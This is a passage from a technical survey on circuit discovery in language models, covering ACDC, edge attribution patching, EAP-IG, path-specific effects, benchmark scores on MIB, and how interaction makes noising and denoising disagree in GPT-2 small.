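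Circuits also overlap more under stricter tests, which exclude many of the alternatives but not all. Chen and colleagues varied the order in which ACDC, an automated method that removes edges with little effect, visited the heads in each layer. When removed edges carried zeros, the resulting circuits had 302 of 6,951 edges in common, or about 4%. When removed edges carried activations from corrupted prompts, they had 174 of 608 in common, or 29%. With Edge Pruning, a method that learns which edges to keep, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4% when the circuits only had to choose the right name, and by 34% when they had to match the model's whole output.

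Researchers disagree about whether circuits with different edges are different mechanisms. Chen and colleagues think they are, and argue that they operate side by side in the normal model. Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded the opposite from their own experiments. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that requires continuing a sequence by copying from an earlier occurrence. Some circuits came from prompts with common tokens and others from prompts with rare ones. The circuits had different edges, but repeated searches on the same kind of token also produced different edges. Circuits found with one kind of token generally worked on the others too. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most conditions retained at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

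To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components. The tests distinguished the circuits for the two rules. They conclude that search methods draw one sample from a class of interchangeable circuits. By this standard, the low overlap that Chen and colleagues found does not establish that the model has several mechanisms for the indirect-object task. That would require evidence that the circuits process the names differently when the model is in a state close to a normal run.

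Choosing finer or coarser components does not remove the difficulty. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of heads and MLPs were consistent across examples of a task but overlapped heavily between tasks, because they contained mostly the same MLPs. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to their task but varied from example to example. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their activations with those from other inputs.

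Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation need not be unique to be useful. A circuit may be good enough if it predicts what the model will do or shows how to change it, even if other circuits would work as well. Uniqueness matters more when the goal is to understand how the model arrives at its answer. If the goal is to remove a behaviour, the circuit's completeness matters, because a route it omits may be enough to preserve the behaviour.

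The effect of a particular path does not have this ambiguity. Once the experimenter has fixed the graph, the inputs, the baseline and the output measure, any two researchers who compute the effect will get the same result. They may disagree only about which few paths to call the circuit.

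## Estimating the effects of many edges and paths

GPT-2 small has far too many paths to test one by one. In each of its 12 layers, a path can go through one of 12 attention heads or skip attention along the residual stream, which makes 13 options. It can then go through the MLP or skip it, which gives 26 routes per layer and $26^{12}$, or about $10^{17}$, through the whole model. Testing a billion paths per second would take about three years for one pair of prompts. The number rises to about $3 \times 10^{22}$ if we count a head's query, key and value as separate inputs, and it rises further if we also distinguish paths by the tokens they pass through.

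There are far fewer edges. The embedding and the 13 components of each layer make 157 senders. The receivers are the three inputs of each head, the input of each MLP and the final state, 445 in all. Each receiver reads only from earlier senders, so with layers $l$ from 0 to 11 the number of edges is

$$\sum_{l=0}^{11} 36\,(1+13l) \;+\; \sum_{l=0}^{11} (13+13l) \;+\; 157 \;=\; 31{,}320 + 1{,}014 + 157 \;=\; 32{,}491$$

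Exact edge patching needs one forward pass per edge for every pair of prompts, so 100 pairs take more than three million passes in GPT-2 small, which is slow but possible. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared methods of finding circuits in four models but ran exact edge patching on only the two smallest, because it was too slow for the larger ones.

### Pruning edges one at a time

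Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the backward search that researchers had been doing by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC, works as follows:

1. Start with the full graph and go through its nodes from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, take one incoming edge, replace what it carries with the value from the corrupted run, and run the model.
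3. Measure how far the output is from that of the intact model. If the replacement has increased this distance by less than a threshold $\tau$, leave the edge corrupted for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Continue until every edge has had its turn.

The distance is the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

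ACDC measures the effect of corrupting each edge without approximation, but only after corrupting many others, so the result is not the edge's effect in the intact model. If either of two edges is enough to preserve the model's behavior, ACDC discards whichever it tests first and keeps the other. Testing each edge separately in the intact model would miss both.

GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. On this task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. It was less reliable on two tiny transformers that run a known algorithm. There it recovered the circuit perfectly when removed edges carried zeros, but did poorly when they carried activations from corrupted prompts.

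### A linear estimate for every edge

Edge attribution patching replaces the separate forward passes with a gradient, the rate at which the output changes as an activation changes. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to whole graphs. Let $z_u$ be the output of sender $u$ and $x_v$ the input of receiver $v$. The estimated fall in the output when the edge from $u$ to $v$ carries its corrupted value is

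$$\left(z_u(a) - z_u(a')\right)^{\top} \left.\frac{\partial Y}{\partial x_v}\right|_{a}$$

Two forward passes, one clean and one corrupted, give the differences for all 157 senders, and one backward pass gives the gradients for all 445 receivers. Each edge's score is then the product of two vectors already in memory. Syed and colleagues averaged the absolute scores over many prompt pairs and kept the highest-scoring edges. They describe the number of passes ACDC needs as exponential in the number of nodes, which seems to be an overstatement. ACDC tests each edge once, so the number of passes grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. Even so, ACDC needs 32,491 passes here, far more than the three needed to score every edge from differences and gradients.

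The estimate is exact if the output depends linearly on what the edge carries. The two small networks from earlier show what happens when it doesn't. The edge is the one from $f_0$ to $f_1$, where $f_1(A)$ is $A^2$ in network 1 and $6\max(0, A-6)$ in network 2:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact effect, starting from the clean run | 12 | 12 |
| Gradient at the clean run | 2 × 8 = 16 | 6 × 6 = 36 |
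| Exact effect, starting from the corrupted run | 4 | 0 |
| Gradient at the corrupted run | 2 × 0 = 0 | 6 × 0 = 0 |
| Gradient averaged while only $f_0$ changes | 2 × 6 = 12 | 6 × 2 = 12 |
| Gradient averaged while the whole input changes | 2 × 4 = 8 | 6 × 1.5 = 9 |

In network 2, the clean value of $A$ is 8, where the gradient is steep. The estimate applies that gradient to the whole decrease in $A$, but $f_1$ becomes flat at 6, so the estimate is three times too large. In network 1, the gradient at the corrupted run is zero, so the estimate is zero even though the effect is 4.

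The output measure can also make the gradient zero. The KL divergence between the clean run and itself is zero, its minimum, so its gradient there is zero for every edge. Edge attribution patching therefore cannot use this measure, at least not from the clean run, although ACDC can. Syed and colleagues used measures such as the logit difference instead.

Syed and colleagues checked the estimates against exact patching in a small transformer that completes Python documentation. The fit was poor, with an $R^2$ of 0.27, and the estimates were on average about twice the true effects. For the worst outliers, the effect levelled off as the edge moved towards its corrupted value, much as in network 2. Yet on two of three tasks, edge attribution patching was better than ACDC at recovering the circuits that researchers had found by hand. Inaccurate estimates can still recover a circuit, because the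 important edges only need to rank near the top. The hand-found circuits are also an imperfect standard, as Syed and colleagues acknowledge. On the documentation task, running ACDC on the edges selected by edge attribution patching worked better than edge attribution patching alone.

One way to reduce the error from curvature is to average the gradient over several points between the two runs. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced this as edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG, and reported that it finds more faithful circuits. According to the same paper, a circuit that overlaps with a known one doesn't always preserve the model's behaviour.

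There are two common versions of EAP-IG. One blends the input embeddings of the two prompts, and Mueller and colleagues ran it with five steps. The other blends activations inside the model, one layer at a time, so it needs twelve times as many passes in GPT-2 small. In the small networks, moving only $f_0$ gives the exact answer of 12. Blending the inputs moves everything that $f_1$ reads, giving 8 and 9, which lie between the exact effects from the clean and the corrupted baseline. Input blending therefore no longer estimates the effect of any particular patch, but its ranking may still be better because a zero slope at one end doesn't by itself make the estimate zero. The estimate can still be wrong if the model's behavior changes abruptly between two of the five points, or if the model responds strangely to embeddings halfway between two names.

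### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, studied where gradient estimates fail in models too large for exact patching. In Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, a 1,024-token prompt produces 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. They scored nodes, not edges, but both problems they found also affect edges.

The first problem is saturated attention. When only one key changes, a head's attention to that token is an S-shaped function of the match between query and key. Suppose the match is 6 in the clean run, which gives the token 99.8% of the attention, and −2 after patching, which gives it 12%. Attention falls by about 88 percentage points. But the curve is almost flat at 6, with a slope of about 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the fall is only 8 × 0.0025, or 2 percentage points. A gradient is therefore likely to miss the effect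 of a query or key when the head attends strongly to one token, as heads with a clear function often do.

The correction is to recompute the attention weights with the patched query or key and use the gradient only for the computation after them. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes. In Pythia-12B, on prompts about cities, the correction accounted for most of the improvement among attention nodes.

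The second problem Kramár and colleagues identify arises when a node acts by two routes whose effects nearly cancel. If one route contributes 10 and the other −9, the true effect is 1. But if the gradient overestimates the size of the second contribution by a tenth, making it −9.9, the estimated effect is only 0.1, and a node that matters drops far down the ranking. Their solution, GradDrop, computes the scores once for each layer, each time with the gradient through that layer set to zero, and then averages the absolute values. Zeroing the gradient is equivalent to freezing the layer at its clean output, so each score is a linear estimate of a path-specific effect, the node's effect along all routes that avoid the layer.

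GradDrop needs an extra backward pass per layer, and it gives a high score to a node whose routes really do cancel, even though patching that node changes nothing. Kramár and colleagues remove these false positives by using the scores to decide which nodes to patch exactly, and in what order. They then patch random groups of the remaining nodes to bound the size of any effect they missed. They call attribution patching with both corrections AtP\*.

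### Token positions

Most of these methods give an edge a single score for the whole prompt. In the indirect-object circuit, the connection from the previous-token heads to the induction heads matters at "went", but a circuit that includes this edge includes it at all 14 tokens. Opposite effects can also cancel, so an edge that raises the logit difference by 3 at one token and lowers it by 3 at another scores zero, and the search discards it. An edge between two heads also doesn't show which token the second head read from, which was half the explanation of the name movers.

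Giving each token its own copy of the graph increases the number of edges for this prompt from 32,491 to about 455,000. It also requires a new kind of edge, because attention moves information between copies. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) adds these edges and scores them separately for the query at the token where the head writes and for the key and value at each token it reads. The method computes the head's output with each query, key or value patched, then estimates the effect of the new output on the answer. Like AtP\*, it computes the softmax exactly and approximates only the steps after it, so saturated attention should be less of a problem than in ordinary edge attribution.

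Positions are meaningful only if they match between prompts. The fifth token is "went" in one template and may be part of a name in another, so averaging by position over such prompts would mix effects at unrelated tokens. Circuits that specify positions are therefore easiest to find on prompts built from the same template.

### Why edge scores do not give path scores

Each edge lies on many paths, and its score covers all of them. For example, information can reach the S-inhibition head 8.6 in $26^8$ ways through the eight layers below it, and it can get from the name mover 9.9 to the output in $2 \times 26^2$ ways. Multiplying these shows that the edge from head 8.6 to head 9.9 lies on about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ paths.

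Knowing the score of every edge does not separate the effects of paths that share a node. Suppose heads A and B write to an MLP, heads C and D read from it, and each of the four edges has an effect of 1. These scores would be the same if all of A's effect went to C and all of B's to D, if all of A's went to D and all of B's to C, or if each of the four possible paths carried an effect of 0.5.

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, proposed a way to score a single path, called Isolating Path Effects. Their algorithm walks along the path from the input and keeps track of one quantity, the change in what each node passes to the next. Let $f_k$ be the function that node $k$ computes, $x_k$ its clean input and $x_0'$ the corrupted input at the start. Then

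$$\Delta_0 = f_0(x_0') - f_0(x_0), \qquad \Delta_k = f_k(x_k + \Delta_{k-1}) - f_k(x_k)$$

The experimenter adds the last change to the clean final state and compares the new prediction with the old one. Every node on the path receives clean values from everywhere except its predecessor. Each node's new output reaches only the next node on the path, whereas in ordinary edge patching the receiver's new output reaches every node that reads it. The result is therefore the effect of that one path, measured from the clean baseline, as one would get by corrupting a single copy of the input in Treeify. For the path through $f_0$ and $f_1$ in network 1, $f_0$ passes on a change of −2, $f_1$ turns this into $2^2 - 4^2 = -12$, and the output falls from 20 to 8. Each test takes little compute because it runs only the nodes on the path.

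There are still too many paths to score each one, so Brunello and colleagues search backwards from the output. They score short paths that end at the output, extend those above a threshold by one more node at the front, and drop the rest. This assumes that no complete path has a larger effect than the partial path it extends, which is false when influences cancel. If one path through a head contributes 5 and another −5, the partial path that starts at the head scores near zero, and the search drops both. They also considered a forward search guided by gradients, but the estimates were poor in the lower layers, where the early decisions matter most.

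On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the search found 97.5% of the nodes and 47.6% of the edges in Wang and colleagues' circuit. These percentages don't account for nodes and edges the search wrongly included, and a low enough threshold would include every node and edge. Lowering the threshold also requires more computation, because the number of paths to evaluate grows exponentially. Brunello and colleagues consider the current version unsuitable for much larger models.

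Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, instead rewrite the network so that paths no longer share a nonlinear MLP. They treat the MLP's response to a sum of inputs as the sum of its responses to each input, plus a compensation term for the difference. In GPT-2 small, this gives 29 components per layer, whose outputs add up exactly to the original layer's output. They then prune the graph with ACDC and look for chains that survive when a prompt requires a given skill, such as induction, but not when they alter the prompt to remove that skill.

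Deleting these chains changed the model's answer on almost every prompt, while deleting a similar number of random paths had much less effect. This is not a very demanding test, because the chains were chosen for surviving the pruning so often. The compensation term can also be large. In network 1, $f_1$ receives 2 from the skip connection and 2 from $f_0$. It outputs 4 for each input alone but 16 for their sum, so half of its output can't be attributed to either path alone.

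### Scores on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers used to evaluate each new method on their own tasks with their own measures, which made results hard to compare. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller et al., 2025) fixes the prompts, corrupted inputs and models. Its circuit track covers indirect object identification, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions, using models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B.

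A method has to supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards. With $m$ for the logit difference, $\mathcal{N}$ for the full model and $\varnothing$ for the model with every component corrupted, the faithfulness of a circuit $\mathcal{C}$ is

$$f(\mathcal{C}) = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Two scores summarise it over all sizes, where $\mathcal{C}_k$ contains a proportion $k$ of the edges:

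$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(\mathcal{C}_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(\mathcal{C}_k)\right| dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task well. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower for circuits that behave like the full model, with zero being a perfect match. The two can conflict, because a circuit that leaves out components that lower the right answer's logit, such as the negative name movers, can have a larger logit difference than the full model. Circuits that doubled the model's logit difference at every size would have a CPR of 2, which is very good, and a CMD of 1, which is worse than random.

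The table gives results for the methods above, from Brunello and colleagues and from Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, a competition based on the benchmark. Each cell contains CPR, then CMD:

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.28 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.73 |
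| Exact edge patching | 2.30 / 0.02 | 1.21 / 0.49 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| Edge attribution patching | 1.20 / 0.03 | 0.26 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 1.85 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 1.82 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.01 | 0.77 / 0.05 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 1.19 / 0.04 |
| Isolating Path Effects | 2.24 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.54 |

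The CPR and CMD values in a cell often can't come from the same circuits. The definitions imply that CMD is at least the difference between CPR and 1, so circuits with a CPR of 2.30 must have a CMD of at least 1.30. Presumably the evaluation ranks edges by signed effect for CPR and by absolute effect for CMD.

Exact patching isn't clearly the best method on either Qwen task, although it measures what the gradient methods only estimate. In a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit, it picked out the right edges less well than a random ordering, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.28 against 0.44. EAP-IG with blended activations reached 0.81. They suggest that exact patching did badly because only a small number of prompts was practical to use, and because scoring edges one at a time poorly predicts the effect of changing many together. The second explanation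 also applies to the gradient methods, so it can't account for the whole gap.

The hybrid ensemble averages the scores of three attribution methods and a learned mask. Another team in the competition dropped edges whose effect changed sign between samples of prompts, and got some of the best CMD scores. Isolating Path Effects came close to exact patching on GPT-2 small but barely beat random edges on CPR in Qwen, probably because its search covered too little of the deeper model. Brunello and colleagues entered the benchmark by giving each edge the sum of the scores of all the paths it lies on, so the results are weak evidence of whether the scores of individual paths were right.

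In September 2026, Arora, Acharya and colleagues reported in *Matryoshka attribution* that their method ranked first on the official leaderboard, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The method learns one score per component by gradient descent. At each training step, it picks a random circuit size, blends clean and corrupted values so that components with high scores stay mostly clean, and adjusts the scores to preserve the right answer. One training run therefore produces nested circuits of every size.

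If the 5.6 is an average CPR, the paper's main measure, the circuits favour the right answer more than five times as strongly as the model does, and their average CMD is at least 4.6. Arora and colleagues note that CPR has no upper limit and depends mostly on large circuits. They propose an additional measure that gives small circuits more weight and is based on how often a circuit prefers the right answer. On this measure, their method was ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the type of component. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested Arora and colleagues' published circuits of heads and MLPs and attributed most of the circuits' lead in CPR to overshooting the model. Summed over twelve combinations of model and task, 1 − CMD was 1.0 for these circuits and 9.1 for Vaidyanathan and colleagues' own. First place on the leaderboard is therefore good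 evidence that Arora and colleagues' method finds components that promote the right answer, but not that its circuits reproduce what the model does.

Other methods from 2026 search for circuits differently. *MechRL* (2026) trains an agent by reinforcement learning to do the pruning, and *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports CPR and CMD comparable to those of edge attribution patching and EAP-IG. Small differences between methods may disappear if the test changes. For every score in the table, the circuit's missing edges carried activations from corrupted prompts. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for running and comparing such methods, notes that using different replacement activations can reverse the methods' ranking.

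## Interaction between a path and the rest of the model

The total effect is 20 in both small networks, but the effects of the four single paths add up to only 12 in network 1 and 8 in network 2. The difference is an interaction, which exists only when two paths carry the clean input together. In network 1 it arises inside $f_1$, which returns 4 for either of its two inputs alone but 16 for both together, 8 more than 4 + 4.

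Measured from the clean run, the same paths add up to too much. The table compares the gain from opening one path in the corrupted run with the loss from corrupting one path in the clean run:

| Path | Network 1, gain from corrupted run | Network 1, loss from clean run | Network 2, gain from corrupted run | Network 2, loss from clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ directly to the output | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
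| $f_0$, then directly to the output | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| $x$ directly to $f_1$ | 4 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| $f_0$, then $f_1$ | 4 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Sum | 12 | 28 | 8 | 32 |
| Total effect | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Measured from the corrupted baseline, the effect of each route into $f_1$ excludes the interaction, so the path effects sum to 8 less than the total effect in network 1 and 12 less in network 2. Measured from the clean baseline, each of these effects includes the full interaction, because removing either route eliminates it, so the sum exceeds the total effect by the same amounts. Comparing the baselines also shows where the interaction occurs, since the effects of the routes into $f_1$ differ between them, while those of routes that go straight to the output do not.

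This can make percentages misleading. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* criticises an earlier practice of reporting each path's effect as a proportion of the sum of these effects, because that sum does not generally equal the total effect. In network 1, the effect of the path through $f_0$ and $f_1$, measured from the corrupted baseline, is a third of the sum but a fifth of the total effect.

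The effects add up if we switch the paths one after another and measure each with the earlier ones already switched, as the same paper does. In network 1, we might first switch the two direct routes, which add 2 each, then the route from $x$ into $f_1$, which adds 4, and finally the route through $f_0$ and $f_1$, which adds 12, for a sum of 20. If we switch the last two in the opposite order, their shares are swapped, and there is no reason in the network to prefer either order.

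### Splitting the total effect into three parts

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues worked out what interaction means for patching a single component of a transformer. Let $h$ be what the component $M$ adds to the residual stream on the clean input and $r$ what its bypass adds, with $h'$ and $r'$ for the corrupted values. The output is some function $\Phi$ of the two, and the four possible runs are:

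| | Component clean | Component corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass clean | $\Phi(r,h) = Y(a)$ | $\Phi(r,h') = Y(a, M(a'))$ |
| Bypass corrupted | $\Phi(r',h) = Y(a', M(a))$ | $\Phi(r',h') = Y(a')$ |

Changing only the component in the corrupted run gives the pure indirect effect, and changing only the bypass gives the pure direct effect:

$$\mathrm{PIE} = \Phi(r',h) - \Phi(r',h'), \qquad \mathrm{PDE} = \Phi(r,h') - \Phi(r',h')$$

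Subtracting both from the total effect leaves the interaction:

$$\mathrm{INT} = \mathrm{TE} - \mathrm{PIE} - \mathrm{PDE} = \Phi(r,h) - \Phi(r',h) - \Phi(r,h') + \Phi(r',h')$$

We can also group the four terms by row:

$$\mathrm{INT} = \underbrace{\left[\Phi(r,h) - \Phi(r,h')\right]}_{\text{noising}} - \underbrace{\left[\Phi(r',h) - \Phi(r',h')\right]}_{\text{denoising}}$$

So the total effect is the pure indirect effect plus the pure direct effect plus the interaction, and the noising effect is the denoising effect plus the interaction. Both identities are bookkeeping and hold for any network. For $f_0$ in the two small networks, they give:

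| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pure indirect effect (denoising $f_0$) | 6 | 6 |
| Pure direct effect | 6 | 2 |
| Interaction | 8 | 12 |
| Total effect | 20 | 20 |
| Noising $f_0$ | 14 | 18 |

The interaction can even be the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells an example by Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates proteins in the body and then attacks the disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins can fight the disease alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the drug works.

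### Natural, pure and total

The names of these quantities are a mess. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland split the total effect into a "pure direct" and a "total indirect" effect in 1992, and Pearl later adopted their direct effect but called it "natural". VanderWeele (2013), in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*, then showed that what researchers often take as the indirect effect consists of a "pure" indirect effect and a mediated interaction. The terms correspond as follows:

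| Quantity | Pearl | VanderWeele | Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$, denoising | natural indirect effect | pure indirect effect | pure indirect effect |
| $Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$, noising | minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change | total indirect effect | natural indirect effect |
| $Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a')$ | natural direct effect | pure direct effect | pure direct effect |

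Pearl's natural indirect effect is thus the same as VanderWeele's pure indirect effect. In a paper, "natural indirect effect" may refer to either direction of patching, and only the formula shows which.

Epidemiologists also use a four-part decomposition, which Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) explain in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*. It splits the pure (or natural) direct effect into a controlled direct effect, with the mediator fixed at some chosen level, and a "reference interaction", which corrects for that choice. Holding $f_0$ at 6 in network 2 gave a controlled direct effect of 14. The natural direct effect is 2, so the reference interaction is −12. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* notes that the reference interaction is zero if the mediator is fixed at its baseline level. Patching experiments use that level, so three parts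 are enough.

### Does only denoising isolate a path?

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues describe the denoising effect as the effect that flows only through the component. They say that noising was supposed to measure this effect, but that the interaction inflates or deflates the result. If they are right, this is a serious problem, since they also say that noising is now the default way to measure a component's importance.

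Their arithmetic is right, but the conclusion that noising fails to isolate a path doesn't follow. Pearl proved that the total effect equals the natural direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, from the new input back to the old one. Rearranged in the notation used here, this means

$$Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) = -\left[\,Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a)\,\right]$$

and the bracket is a path-specific effect as Pearl defines it. The clean run is the baseline, the input changes to the corrupted prompt, and the only open edges are those on paths through $M$. The bypass edges are closed, just as in denoising, except that they carry clean values. In network 1, the two paths through $f_0$ have losses of 2 and 12 from the clean run, which add up to the noising effect of 14.

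The interaction also stays the same if we swap $a$ and $a'$ in its formula. It is therefore equally valid to take the clean run as the baseline and say that noising measures the pure effect, while denoising is off by the interaction. Whether an effect is "pure" depends on the baseline. In medicine, the untreated state is an obvious baseline, but for two prompts that differ only in which of two names comes second, the choice is arbitrary.

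Denoising measures what a component's clean output can do when the rest of the model is corrupted, while noising measures what the model loses without that output when the rest is intact. Noising seems better suited to explaining how a model answers an ordinary prompt, because it leaves most of the model in its ordinary state. In network 2, for example, noising detects that $f_1$ depends on $f_0$ in the clean run, but denoising does not. However, noising can also miss a component that contributes to the answer if other components would compensate for its loss.

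Averaging the effects in the two directions gives shares that add up to the total. For $f_0$ and its bypass, the averages are 10 and 10 in network 1, and 12 and 8 in network 2. Each side gets half of the interaction. This matches the two-player case of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. However, averaging can hide differences between components, since an average of 10 could come from 6 and 14 or from 10 and 10, which describe quite different components.

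### Interaction as curvature

The size of an interaction depends on how far the corruption moves the component, how far it moves the bypass, and how sharply the later computation bends in between. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues make this exact. Let $\Psi(z)$ be the output as a function of the residual stream $z$ to which the component writes, and let

$$\delta_M = h - h', \qquad \delta_B = r - r', \qquad z' = r' + h'$$

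The four runs then give the values of $\Psi$ at the corners of a parallelogram with sides $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$:

$$\mathrm{INT} = \left[\Psi(z' + \delta_M + \delta_B) - \Psi(z' + \delta_B)\right] - \left[\Psi(z' + \delta_M) - \Psi(z')\right]$$

Each bracket is the change in output caused by moving the stream by $\delta_M$. Their difference is how much this change itself changes when the stream also moves by $\delta_B$. That is a second derivative, added up over the parallelogram. If $\Psi$ is smooth,

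$$\mathrm{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar H\, \delta_B, \qquad |\mathrm{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max_{z}\|\nabla^2\Psi(z)\|$$

where $\bar H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, averaged over the parallelogram, and the maximum is over the same region.

In network 1, $\Psi(A) = A + A^2$, whose second derivative is 2 everywhere. Both $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ are 2, so the interaction is $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$. The formula does not apply to network 2, because the second derivative does not exist at the kink at $A = 6$. The four runs still give an interaction of 12. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues show that the usual parts of a transformer, including softmax, layer normalisation and the GeLU function in GPT-2's MLPs, are smooth enough for the formula to apply.

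The interaction is zero in any of these cases:

- The corruption leaves the component or its bypass unchanged.
- The later computation is linear, up to a constant, over the parallelogram.
- The later computation is nonlinear, but the effects of the component and the bypass still add, for example because one neuron reads only the component and another reads only the bypass.

The product of $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ also explains why similar prompts tend to have little interaction, since both factors shrink with the difference between the inputs. With a clean input of 0.2 instead of 2, network 1 has a total effect of 0.56 and an interaction of 0.08, or 14% of the total instead of 40%.

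Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues checked part of this in GPT-2 small. They took six heads from the indirect-object circuit and moved each head's patched activation gradually from its clean to its corrupted value. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, as the formula predicts if the average curvature stays about the same along the way. However, they varied only $\delta_M$ and left the bypass at its full distance. The bound is also only an upper limit, and the maximum curvature may be very large in a deep network, so small changes in activations make a small interaction likely but don't guarantee it.

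### How often the two directions disagree

To see whether interaction matters in practice, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues patched every attention head in both directions and ranked the heads by average effect. They used exact patching rather than gradient estimates. The rank correlation between the two lists is 1 if they agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated:

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
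|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, three new names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object, three new names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In the Greater-Than task, the model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. In the agreement task, the corrupted prompt switches one word between singular and plural.

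The paper attributes the differences mainly to how similar the clean and corrupted prompts are. The best evidence is the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, where changing only the corruption lowers the correlation from 0.919 to 0.509. Greater-Than fits this explanation less well. In the prompts used for a later case study of that task, the corruption only replaces the last two digits of the first year with "01", so the texts are nearly identical. If the correlations come from the same prompts, similarity has to mean similarity of activations, which readers can't judge from the prompts themselves.

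A low rank correlation also somewhat exaggerates the disagreement. Most heads have almost no effect on a given task, so their order is largely random, yet they count as much in this statistic as the heads with substantial effects. On the indirect-object task, one head ranks 52nd by denoising with an average effect of 0.001 ± 0.003. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads and GPT-2 small has 144. If a larger share of GPT-2 XL's heads are irrelevant to the task, that alone could lower the correlation. The figures for individual heads are therefore more informative than the correlation.

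Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues point out that Vig and colleagues found nearly equal effects in both directions for attention heads on pairs of sentences that differed by one pronoun. Assuming no interaction was therefore harmless in that case, but the assumption may not hold for other prompts.

It also holds in many of the artificial models researchers use to test their methods. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the true circuit is known. It stores each variable of the program in its own part of the residual stream, orthogonal to the others, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can arise only if some operation combines the patched variable with another that the corruption also changes. In 99 of 129 such programs, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. Conmy and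 colleagues tested ACDC on such compiled transformers, but success on them is little evidence of how well a method handles interaction in a trained model.

### Heads in the indirect-object circuit

The indirect-object circuit has heads with known roles, so one can compare those roles with the interactions. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues used 1,000 prompt pairs, with three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt. The effects below are average changes in the logit difference:

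| Head | Role | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 | +0.294 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | +0.821 | +0.378 | −0.443 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.214 | +1.236 |
| 8.10 | S-inhibition | +0.254 | +0.960 | +0.706 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.082 | +1.062 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | +0.544 | +0.544 |
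| 4.11 | Previous-token | +0.001 | +0.451 | +0.451 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | +0.365 |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.849 | −0.828 | +0.021 |

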